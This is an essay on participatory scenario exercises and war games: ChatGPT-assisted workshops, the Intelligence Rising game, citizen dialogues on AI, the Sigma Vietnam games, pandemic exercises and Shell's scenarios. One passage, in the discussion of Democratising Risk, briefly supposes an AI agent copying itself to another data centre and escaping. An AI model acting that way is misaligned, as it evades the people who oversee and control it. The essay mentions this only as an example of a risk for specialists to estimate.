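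In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues combined human participants with ChatGPT in a workshop about the future of recycling in the Swedish city of Borås. Ten managers from the municipal energy and environment company split into two groups. Each group chose one direction for each of seven trends, such as whether energy would be cheap or scarce. While the managers listened to a presentation, the facilitator gave their choices to ChatGPT, which drafted a scenario for each group. The managers then discussed what each scenario would mean for the company.

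The drafts were useful partly because people disagreed with them. Some managers had considered one development bad, but a ChatGPT draft presented it as good news, and this started a discussion. The six managers who answered a survey afterwards tended to agree that ChatGPT had added value and that creating a scenario had given them a sense of ownership. They were closer to neutral on whether the method was clear.

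The study had no comparison group, so the managers might have felt just as much ownership of scenarios that a person had drafted. Half of the respondents thought their own scenario captured the future best. Persson and colleagues conclude from this that people were not biased towards their own scenario, but an unbiased group choosing among four scenarios would pick their own only about a quarter of the time, and six answers are too few to show whether there was a bias. The workshop used ChatGPT 3.5, and a current model would write much better drafts.

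The AI didn't make the managers' choice of societies more varied. The two groups picked the same direction for four of the seven trends, and both assumed that recycling would reach its maximum extent. A facilitator could have asked the model for a society in which recycling fails.

Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026) proposes another way to combine AI and human players. AI players would run through a scenario thousands of times before people play, to show the range of outcomes. This could help the designer decide which starting conditions are worth testing with people. But the runs show only what the model does, so people could still produce an outcome that never appears in them. AI can also play the opponent in a human game. In October 2026, the US military was planning a tournament in which service members would fight an AI-controlled adversary, as Harper (2026) reports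 in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*.

When an exercise combines people and AI, the order in which they contribute matters. Fröhling and colleagues warn that AI suggestions can nudge people towards ideas that are already common in the training data. In an exercise about delivery robots, it would therefore be safer for couriers, residents and officials to write their own lists before seeing the model's. If they then held a role-play, an AI could play any party that refused to come.

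A fair comparison would give equal working hours to three teams: people meeting without AI, one analyst with AI, and people meeting with AI. Judges would count the decision points that passed all four tests, without knowing which team had found them. If the analyst with AI found as many as the other teams, a city could hold workshops only when it needs people's consent or cooperation.

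## Who should take part, and who is left out?

A city that needs people's consent or cooperation still has to decide whom to invite. There are three good reasons to include someone: they know something useful, they can act on the findings, or they will bear the harm if things go wrong. Each reason produces a different guest list and tends to turn up a different kind of decision point. For a workshop on delivery robots, the lists might look like this:

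| Reason to invite them | Who comes | What they help to find |
|---|---|---|
| They know something | Robot engineers, accident researchers, couriers | Workable options and signposts, such as the fleet size at which near misses start to rise |
| They can act | The official who issues licences, the robot company's head of operations, the police | Choices that someone in the room has the power to make, such as whether a licence requires crash reports |
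| They will bear the harm | Wheelchair users, parents of small children, couriers | Choices about which harms are acceptable, such as whether robots may use the pavement at all |

Couriers appear twice because they know the streets and may also lose their jobs. *Scenarios in Computing Research* treats this kind of lived experience as a form of expertise.

Writing down why each guest is there shows what the group loses if they don't come. Without the engineers, participants may propose a shutdown switch that cannot work, and without the licensing official, they may give the council a power it doesn't have. If no wheelchair users come, the group may agree on a good way to count blocked pavements but never ask whether the robots should be on the pavement at all.

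The semiconductor workshop in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* brought together 18 experts, nine from industry, five from universities and four from policy. Most lived in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, and few were women. They were well placed to work out what governments and companies could do, but they also proposed remedies for hazards to workers and for poorer countries' lack of access to chips. One of their main ideas was a traffic-light label showing the emissions from making a device, while a chip factory worker might have cared more about the chemicals that manufacturers keep secret.

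### Who comes to AI exercises?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues published fairly detailed data on who played Intelligence Rising. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the US, seven in four other countries and eight entirely online. None of the in-person games was in China, although two of the four teams usually represent Chinese actors.

Five games took place at conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people, which the organisers reached by word of mouth. These included seven university courses, seven think tanks or NGOs, six student groups, six training courses, four AI companies and two insurance companies. No category covers government departments, unions or members of the public, though three games come under "other".

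In at least 10 games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic, which is plausible. But it also means most of the groups came from one fairly small social circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose half the people who understand AI policy favour a pause in development, but those who favour it are four times as likely to hear about the game from a friend. About 80% of the players will then favour a pause. Holding 43 games instead of one would give a more precise estimate of what that circle of friends believes, but it wouldn't correct this bias.

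Organisers can check for this by asking players' opinions before the game. If eight out of ten players want a pause both beforehand and afterwards, their agreement at the end is weak evidence of what the game taught them. A harder test would be to run the same game with trade unionists or Chinese engineers and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

### What did members of the public add?

*Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, describes dialogues with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia in the second half of 2024. Some groups discussed generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and others discussed facial processing, which includes recognising people by their faces. The researchers had earlier asked 61 policymakers and advisers what they wanted to learn from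 the public.

The organisers chose partly at random from the people who registered, so that each group would have a balance of men and women and a mix of ages and knowledge of AI. They paid everyone who took part. The workshops lasted six hours, or three and a half in Japan:

1. One or two weeks beforehand, participants received background material that experts had checked.
2. In groups of mostly four to seven, they tried out free AI tools.
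3. Each group chose one of three topics and a "what if" question, such as what would happen if facial processing became an established police tool.
4. They mapped the direct and indirect consequences, using cards that described risks from academic research. They then voted on which consequences mattered most and judged how likely and how serious these were.
5. They listed who could act, then used backcasting to find measures that would lead to a future they wanted.

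Afterwards, between 96% and 100% of participants thought generative AI could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. For facial processing, the figure ranged from 75% to 100%. More than nine in ten wanted legally binding rules for each technology. These percentages come from small groups. The 284 participants were spread across six countries, an average of about 47 per country, and split between the two technologies.

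Participants disagreed more about who should be in charge. Asked whom they would trust most to make AI safe, people in Nigeria and Bolivia chose the companies that develop it. Those discussing facial processing rated an international AI safety institute highly, while those discussing generative AI favoured an independent regulator. Governments ranked second or third everywhere except Bolivia and Mexico. An analyst who copies a decision point from Germany to Bolivia could therefore assign the decision to an institution that Bolivians don't trust to make it.

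Participants discussing facial processing also wanted limits on its use, ways to opt out and a continuing public dialogue about what governments and companies were doing. Indian and German participants were more critical of the technology than Bolivian, Nigerian and Japanese participants, who still recognised its risks. Researchers already discuss most of the risks that participants listed, such as bias, inaccurate results and loss of privacy. The organisers had handed out cards about such risks, so the dialogues cannot show which risks participants would have thought of by themselves.

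*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* is closer to the format of a decision point, because participants had to name an actor and say what it should do. It covers ten harms that generative AI could cause through the news media, such as misinformation, addiction and unemployment.

In the first survey, 40 Americans each read three short stories written by GPT-4 and set five years in the future. After each story, they named four people or organisations that could prevent the harm and an action for each. The researchers merged similar answers into 228 pairs of actor and action, covering 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. In the second survey, 86 other Americans rated how urgent the proposals were and how far they agreed with them.

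| Actor | Share of all 228 proposals | Share of the five most urgent proposals for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

Participants thought of the government most often, but they considered its proposed actions less urgent than those of publishers and schools. Fact-checking ranked highest, while bans and strict limits on AI consistently ranked near the bottom. Participants liked nearly every proposal, with an average agreement of 5.65 out of 7, so the ratings are more useful for comparing proposals than for judging overall support.

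Participants suggested some actors that AI regulation usually leaves out. They wanted schools to teach people to question AI-generated news, and unions to make employers treat workers fairly when AI replaces them. Rare suggestions could also be popular. Only one proposal in the first survey would have required companies to get users' consent before training personalisation algorithms, but the second group rated it among the most urgent responses to people's loss of control.

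Other proposals show why lay participants need expert help. Some would require more fact-checking than anyone could afford or automate. Others would have governments punish people who share false information, which the researchers warn could lead to mass censorship. Participants did not have to include a deadline or a signpost, so even the sensible proposals are incomplete as decision points.

The researchers also narrowed the results themselves. They replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms with others that an expert thought policy could do more about, and left out some suggestions that depended on families rather than policy. The sample was not representative of Americans. Because the participants never met, the study shows what a wider range of participants can add, but not what people gain from discussion. The study was cheap to run, with participants paid about $460 in total for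 both surveys.

Nearly everyone in the dialogues wanted binding rules, while the Americans in the other study gave bans low ratings. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a rule can be binding without being a ban, and none of the dialogues took place in the US. An official who quotes either study as "what the public wants" would need to say which public was asked and what the question was.

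### Is a small field a poor judge of risk?

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that far more people should have a say in judging the largest risks, an argument they first published in 2021. They criticise the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. They worked in this field themselves, at specialist research centres in Oxford and Cambridge.

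Cremer and Kemp's democratic argument starts from the word "potential" in an influential definition of existential catastrophe by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under that definition, humanity would suffer such a catastrophe if a nuclear war killed everyone, but also if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would not put those two futures in the same category. Someone who thinks humanity should overcome its biological limits may also see slower AI development as a danger, while someone else sees the development itself as the danger. Technical knowledge can't settle this disagreement, and Cremer and Kemp think it is wrong for a small, unrepresentative group of experts to settle it for everyone.

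They anticipate the objection that scholars only write papers and don't make decisions. They reply that these scholars deliberately seek influence and have found it. For example, a report by the UN Secretary-General has discussed existential risks, and think tanks have passed researchers' advice to the British government.

They also argue that a like-minded group will make more mistakes. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a less diverse group whose members are individually better. They expect democracy to act as a fail-safe, because voters are unlikely to accept a plan that could kill many of them.

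Values give a stronger reason for broad participation than accuracy does. The problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all agree on which solution is better, so the model does not describe people who disagree about humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp also cite evidence that democracies avoid famines, but that evidence concerns whole countries with elections and a free press. It gives little reason to expect that a workshop with 40 citizens will estimate the risk of a cyberattack more accurately than one with 40 engineers.

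Critics can object that judging advanced AI takes specialist knowledge, since a randomly chosen citizen is unlikely to know whether an AI agent could copy itself to another data centre. Cremer and Kemp can accept much of this, because they want researchers to study how a catastrophe could happen separately from which futures are good. Specialists could estimate the chance that an agent escapes, and a wider group could decide what chance is acceptable. The specialists can also come from more varied backgrounds, since someone who has run a power company's control room may notice a mistake that a group of AI researchers share.

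Including the public is harder when the information is dangerous. A workshop on how to make a virus more infectious should not publish its notes. But secrecy has drawbacks too. Cremer and Kemp think that secrecy about nuclear weapons did more to weaken democratic control than to stop the weapons from spreading. Citizens can often make the important choice without the dangerous details. They don't need instructions for making a virus to decide whether laboratories must accept outside inspections. If the details would change the choice, a small group with security clearance could see them and report its conclusion, although everyone else would then have to trust the group.

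Broad groups are also easy to steer. Citizens who have never thought about facial processing depend on the organisers' briefing, and a company that writes the briefing could get the answer it wants. Experts can be steered too. The transport planners' views on an investment changed according to the scenario they had been assigned. Having people from opposing sides check the briefing should help both groups, but citizens probably need it more.

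### Consulted, but without power

Suppose the council invites wheelchair users to its workshop, listens to them and then issues the licence it had already drafted. The council invited the right people, but the workshop changed nothing, and the council can now say that it consulted disabled people.

Many projects give participants a fairly small role. *Scenarios in Computing Research* sorts 59 studies by how much influence participants had. In 21, researchers only consulted them, for example by asking them to rank options. In 13, participants could change the researchers' ideas, and in 17 they helped to create the scenarios. Only five studies let them own the process, and three had no participants. Even owning the process usually means controlling a research project, which gives participants much less power than controlling a licence or a budget would.

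Cairns and Wright, in *Making scenario interventions matter*, focus on people who live with a decision but are remote from where it is made. A scenario team can think carefully about these people's interests without ever telling them. Even if they take part, more powerful organisations can ignore the result, or praise it in public and work against it in private. For example, a robot company's local manager might agree to slower robots, and headquarters might then overrule the agreement.

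One of their tools is a matrix that places each group by its interest in an issue and its power to influence it. The robot company has a lot of both. Wheelchair users have a strong interest but little power. An insurance company may have considerable power but no interest yet, because it has not had to pay any claims. These positions can change. If robots start injuring people, the insurer may become interested and side with the wheelchair users, and together they could be hard to ignore. Organisers who foresee this can invite the insurer before anyone is injured.

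Cairns and Wright recommend inviting the most senior representatives of each group, so that nobody above them can easily undo what they agree. If a group can't come, they suggest that other participants play its role, citing Green and Armstrong's evidence that acting out a role predicts decisions better than thinking about it. That may help participants anticipate what taxi drivers will do, but it gives the taxi drivers no power. Cairns and Wright also want organisers to keep in touch with participants for years. In a review they cite, researchers found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two of 23 participatory scenario projects, though others may have had effects that nobody recorded.

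Their approach is a conceptual model, and they do not test it. It also depends on stable relations and mutual respect between the groups, which are often missing where people most need a say.

### What can organisers do about it?

Random selection is one remedy for recruitment by word of mouth. The organisers of the citizen dialogues got most of the mix they wanted in every group. However, they selected from people who had already registered, and people who volunteer to discuss AI for a day are probably more interested in it than their neighbours. A city could instead write to randomly chosen addresses, although the people who accept would still be volunteers. The dialogues show that selection can produce a more varied group, but they don't show that such a group finds better decision points.

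Payment makes it easier for people to come if they would otherwise lose a day's wages. The citizen dialogues paid their participants, and the American surveys paid about $16 an hour. By contrast, 22 of the Intelligence Rising games were workshops that the participating groups paid for. None of these projects compared paid and unpaid recruitment, so the size of the effect is unknown, but a courier, for example, would probably struggle to take part without being paid.

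Separate sessions let people work out what they want before they face someone more powerful. Cairns and Wright describe projects in India, Indonesia and the Philippines in which farming communities developed their own scenarios, and others in South Africa where opposing groups worked together. They consider face-to-face discussion between all the groups ideal but unusual. Nobody tested separate sessions against joint ones. A reasonable compromise is for residents and couriers to meet first, write down their demands, and then meet with the company and the council.

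Publishing dissent keeps a report from presenting a divided group as if it agreed. In the American study, the researchers used an AI model to write one-page fact sheets for policymakers that marked which proposals people disagreed about. For example, participants thought it was urgent to discuss whether publishers should limit AI in journalism, but were sharply divided over whether publishers should do it, which an average score would have hidden. The researchers did not check whether policymakers found the sheets useful, so the study is evidence that publishing dissent is feasible, but not that it works.

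A duty to reply addresses participants' lack of power most directly. Before the workshop, the official who will make the decision promises to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, saying whether they accept it and why. The evidence for this is only indirect and comes from Cairns and Wright, who argue that projects need senior people and long-term follow-up. The official can still refuse everything. But if the council rejects a limit on pavement robots, the wheelchair users will have its written reasons before it issues the licence, in time to challenge them.

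## Do the exercises change decisions?

An exercise reduces risk only if participants learn something, someone with authority hears it, this changes a decision, and the change reduces harm. A written reply from the council shows that it heard the participants' recommendations, but the council could still ignore them, or follow them without making anyone safer.

| Step | How to measure it | State of the evidence |
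|---|---|---|
| Participants learn | Ask the same questions before and after | Opinions often change, as they did in the UK workshops on driverless cars, but not necessarily for the better |
| Someone with authority hears | Record who attended and who received the report | Fairly easy to document |
| A decision changes | Compare plans from before and after, and ask the decision-makers why they changed them | Thin: few projects in the review that Cairns and Wright cite had documented lasting effects |
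| Harm falls | Compare similar places with and without an exercise | The well-known cases from Vietnam, pandemic planning and Shell all lack such a comparison |

An exercise can fail at any of these steps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that participants learn something important, a 50% chance that it reaches the right official, a 30% chance that the official changes a decision, and a 50% chance that the new decision reduces harm. The exercise then has only a 6% chance of reducing harm. But if it cost £50,000 and success would prevent £10 million of harm, the expected benefit would be £600,000, or 12 times its cost. These figures are invented, but they show how exercises could be worth holding even if most are ignored.

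### The Vietnam war games

The Pentagon ran the Sigma games between 1962 and 1967 to explore the growing conflict in Southeast Asia. The April 1964 game had three teams of about 15 players, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. One team represented the United States and South Vietnam, another the Vietnamese communists, and the third China. A control team of experts decided the results of their moves.

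In game after game, bombing North Vietnam failed to stop the war, and the United States got stuck in a long and costly fight. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, show that some senior players learned from this. CIA director John McCone and Under Secretary of State George Ball recorded that the games had made them less confident in bombing. Ball cited a recent game in a letter to the secretary of state.

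The results also reached the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, but Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that they reached President Johnson. McNamara, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay all attacked the games as useless or biased. The United States began its sustained bombing campaign in March 1965.

Jacquelyn Schneider thinks the games came too late to change minds. She argues in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* (2024) that games most influence people who have not yet formed an opinion, and McNamara already knew what he wanted. She contrasts the games with ones Thomas Schelling ran about Berlin, which officials said they remembered when a real crisis came. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because it relies on what Schelling and a colleague recalled decades later.

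Johnson also had to consider more than whether bombing would work. According to *Chairmen in Crisis*, an official history (Poole and Andrade, 2013), he put off the basic decisions until after the November 1964 election. He worried that China might intervene and that South Vietnam's government was too weak to survive an escalation.

By the following summer, the time to decide had passed. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes a game for mid-ranking officers and civilians that began on 26 July 1965. Two days later, Johnson announced that he was sending more troops. Senior officials had set aside a few hours to hear the results but cut the briefing to 30 minutes, as Schneider recounts in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024).

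The sceptics had a reasonable case, so it isn't clear that McNamara should have listened to the games' warnings. The control team had to guess how much bombing North Vietnam could endure and how the American public would react. Schneider concedes that guessing correctly doesn't prove the games deserved to be believed. The historian Mark Moyar told the Hoover Institution panel that the games mostly tested gradually increasing pressure rather than the immediate heavy bombing that the military chiefs wanted. If so, the games were better evidence against McNamara's plan than against LeMay's.

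People could also arrive at the same warning without a game. In September 1964, the Army chief of staff, Harold Johnson, argued in writing that if moderate pressure on North Vietnam failed, harsher pressure would only make the North support the insurgents more. Some players on the communist side had commissioned or heard about a RAND study, based on about 145 interviews, which found that the insurgents were highly motivated. The games may therefore have been accurate partly because of ordinary research. McNamara might also have ignored the same warning from an analyst.

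### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about a new strain of influenza. In the scenario, tourists spread the virus from China and officials expect 110 million Americans to fall ill. According to HuffPost's summary of reporting by *The New York Times*, a draft assessment found the country unprepared, and the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

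The timing is a partial defence. The main exercise ended on 16 August 2019 (City of Chicago, 2019). HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading. Its findings begin with legal powers, funding and planning. Nobody could have passed a law and rebuilt the country's supplies in that time.

The longer record is less favorable. GAO's *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditor, found that federal agencies did not routinely look across their findings from biological exercises and real outbreaks for patterns and root causes. An agency could therefore discover a gap that another had already found, and neither would have to close it. The report counted 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and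 2019 that involved several federal agencies. The auditors examined reports on 11 of them and on eight responses to real outbreaks, which contained more than 500 separate findings. They warn that their sample does not represent all the exercises.

Crimson Contagion may have helped in a way that policy documents would not show. Dozens of people from Connecticut's health department took part, and within a year many of them were leading the state's response to COVID-19, according to Government Technology. They could apply anything they had learned directly, without having to pass it on to other decision-makers. But it is unclear whether they did better because of the exercise. Researchers could compare the 15 states whose officials participated with the others, though the states that volunteered may already have been better prepared.

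The lessons of a British exercise did not reach many of the people who needed them. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in 2016, found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports evidence to Britain's COVID-19 inquiry that central government kept the lessons secret from local government. Councils run social care in England, and without the lessons they could hardly prepare for shortages.

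Even people who knew about a problem did not always fix it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes a pandemic readiness board that the government set up in 2017. By February 2018, the board had recognised that planners needed a clearer definition of "vulnerable individuals", but officials did not do enough about it. The inquiry also found that risk assessment in the UK had become disconnected from what services could do. It wants officials to identify the capabilities each risk requires, and to take existing capabilities into account when they assess the size of the risk.

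The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has since recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government said it would aim to publish the lessons of its major exercises within three months unless there was a good reason for secrecy, though it said a report could take up to 12 months (Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). A progress update by the UK Government (2025) covers both the regular exercise and the publication of lessons. Publication would have helped the councils after Cygnus, but the readiness board shows that knowing about a gap is not enough. The inquiry also recommended an action plan within six months of each exercise, which is closer to a changed decision.

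Nobody can say how many lives the government would have saved by acting on the findings of Cygnus. The exercise simulated an influenza pandemic, and COVID-19 is a different disease, so only some of the preparations would have helped.

### Did scenarios prepare Shell for the oil crisis?

The historian Thomas Turnbull examined British government records and the papers of Shell's planner Pierre Wack. He found that events were more complicated than in the account business schools give, in which Wack used scenarios to foresee the 1973 oil crisis and Shell was ready for it.

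When Wack first presented three scenarios to Shell's executives in June 1971, they did little in response (Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*). In September 1972, he warned them more forcefully that the oil market would break around 1975. Arab oil producers cut supplies in October 1973, and the price of oil quadrupled. Wack had correctly identified the danger but expected it about two years too late, which is a good result for a method that isn't designed to make predictions.

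It is less clear whether Shell did anything differently. Bretton Fosbrook, another historian, doubts that the scenarios affected the company's operations. Fosbrook attributes much of Wack's reputation to later self-promotion and to colleagues and journalists who sold management books. Turnbull welcomes this correction but concludes from Wack's papers that his forecasts did influence the company.

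The timing supports some of Fosbrook's doubt. Shell began investing in nuclear power, coal and other businesses in 1967, four years before Wack presented his famous scenarios. Wack's colleague Ted Newland first warned of a coming crisis that same year. Newland's study was also a form of long-range planning, so the episode may count in favour of imagining the future, but it is poor evidence for the workshops and presentations that came later. BP also saw trouble coming and gave the British government a similar warning. To credit the scenarios with Shell's performance, somebody would have to show that Shell did better than rivals who had the same information but used ordinary forecasts.

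The British government's response is easier to follow, because officials wrote so much down:

- **October 1971:** David Barran of Shell and Victor Rothschild, a former Shell research director who now ran the prime minister's policy unit, warned the prime minister, Edward Heath, of an energy crisis in 10 to 25 years. The Treasury and the trade department expected oil prices to fall.
- **November 1971:** Rothschild wrote a briefing on the danger. Heath thought its pessimism would confuse ministers and shelved it.
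- **Spring 1972:** Heath let Rothschild's unit write its own report on energy.
- **May 1973:** The unit presented three scenarios, in which oil rose from $2.20 a barrel to $3.75, $6 or $9. It recommended that the government stop closing coal mines and build power stations that could burn either coal or oil.
- **October 1973:** The embargo began.
- **December 1973:** Shell's head of planning presented the company's proposals to officials. The head of the civil service slept through most of the talk.

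The warning reached the prime minister two years early and led him to commission more work, so it got further than the Sigma results did. But a report arrived only five months before the embargo, too late to build a power station. When the crisis came, one of Rothschild's staff concluded in a draft that saving energy offered "no solution to the immediate crisis".

Shell also had a stake in the advice it gave. It feared that governments would nationalise oil or regulate the companies more tightly, and it hoped that saving energy would weaken the oil producers' bargaining position. Turnbull argues that its planners wanted to shape the future more than to predict it. The planners could also describe a danger without changing what the company told the public. A confidential 1989 Shell document included a scenario in which the world warmed by considerably more than 1.5°C, but the company played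 down climate change in public, according to DeSmog's *Lost Decade* (2023).

### What organisers find out afterwards

It is much harder to find out whether anyone used an exercise's results than whether participants enjoyed it. Davies and colleagues cite other researchers who consider this a weak area of futures work in general. Participants' average enjoyment rating was above the midpoint in both of the Cambridge exercises that used ParEvo, the web application for writing futures in turns.

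By mid-2022, facilitators had completed 19 ParEvo exercises. Their objectives were quite varied:

| Intended effect | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Inform the content of an evaluation | 4 |
| Inform papers in an academic journal | 2 |
| Influence a strategic plan | 1 completed, 1 planned |
| Revise a protocol for managing risk | 1 in progress |
| Change plans for getting research used | 1 in progress |

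Most of the completed exercises on this list were meant to contribute to a paper or an evaluation that someone else would then have to act on. The team that runs ParEvo often can't find out whether even that happened, because facilitators don't have to share their surveys or report what they did next. Davies and colleagues suggest that the variety of the stories might affect what happens after an exercise, but they have not yet tested this.

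Even when a plan changes after an exercise, the exercise may not be the reason. A manager who pays for a workshop on a new strategy probably already wants a new strategy. If the company adopts one six months later, the workshop may have caused the change, improved it or just provided an excuse for it.

### The link to AI policy

For exercises on AI and autonomous systems, the easiest effect to show is that officials heard the discussion, because some of them took part in the Canadian workshop and the European cabinet exercises. The UK government's AI scenarios are more directly connected to decisions because departments can test policies against them. However, a department could test a policy against all five scenarios and still adopt it unchanged, either because it passed or because ministers had already announced it.

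To show that an exercise changed a law or a budget, a researcher would need the draft from before the exercise, the final version, and an explanation from the people who changed it. The researcher would also have to rule out other causes. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways within a week of two real incidents. If the regulator had also held a workshop on roadworks that month, the organisers could easily have claimed that it led to the ban.

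### Can an exercise do harm?

People can mistake a vivid story for a forecast. In one Sigma game, American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before they actually did. This near match may lead an official to put too much trust in the dates of the next game. Planning around a single story can also do harm. Britain's only pandemic strategy in 2020 had been written for influenza, and the inquiry criticised officials for relying on single worst-case scenarios.

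Defenders can reply that planners can offset the influence of one vivid story by rehearsing several different ones. That is a good answer if planners do so, but Cygnus and Crimson Contagion were both about influenza.

Critics also worry that officials who rehearse a race to build advanced AI will come to see it as inevitable. A player who has spent a day trying to beat China may later recommend policies that make a real race more likely. Defenders can point to McCone and Ball, who became less keen on escalation after watching it fail in a game. Players of Intelligence Rising could likewise see that games with an early pause often ended better. Neither example shows what most players conclude. Organisers could find out by asking players before and after the game how likely they think a race is and whether they think an agreement is possible.

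Officials can also use exercises more cynically, by holding one instead of acting. William Bundy, a senior official under Johnson, later called the planning of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. The first Sigma game of 1964 took place during those months, and Schneider suspects that the games served the same purpose. A council could do this with delivery robots by announcing a workshop and letting the fleet grow during six months of preparation. By the time participants met, the limit they wanted might be too expensive to impose.

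Defenders can fairly say that a delay sometimes prevents a rash decision, and that an exercise leaves a record that makes inaction harder to excuse. The record helps only if people outside the government can read it. A council could guard against delay by setting a decision date before it announces the workshop and freezing the size of the fleet until that date.

### An evaluation that could settle it

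Suppose 80 councils expect to license delivery robots in the next two years. Researchers randomly assign 40 councils to hold a workshop and the other 40 to give the same briefing and the same number of paid hours to analysts who work alone.

1. Before the work starts, every council gives the researchers its draft licence and the date on which it will decide.
2. Each workshop or team of analysts writes a list of decision points, with the owner, options, deadline and signpost for each. The researchers store the lists so that nobody can improve them later.
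3. After one year, judges who don't know which method a council used compare its licence with the draft. They check whether the owner decided on time and whether the terms changed in the way the list proposed.
4. After three years, the researchers count injuries, blocked pavements and near misses for every 10,000 deliveries.

If 60% of councils adopted their main proposal after a workshop and 30% did so after an analyst's report, a study of this size would have about a four in five chance of detecting the difference, but it could easily miss a smaller one. Injuries would probably be too rare to compare, so near misses would be more informative. All 80 councils would have to collect them in the same way. Otherwise, a council that introduced crash reports would look more dangerous than one that didn't. A further group of councils that only handed in their drafts would show whether either method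 is better than doing nothing.

A national government can't divide itself into 80 parts, but it could list 20 decisions about AI that it expects to make, randomly choose ten for exercises and give the other ten to analysts. With so few decisions, only a very large difference would be detectable, but several governments could pool their results. Funders could require organisers to report back after one and three years, which would solve the problem that the ParEvo team ran into.

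The results would also show organisers what to fund next. If workshops produced better lists but councils issued the same licences, organisers would need to work on reaching the people who decide. If the licences changed but near misses were just as common, participants had probably picked the wrong decision points.
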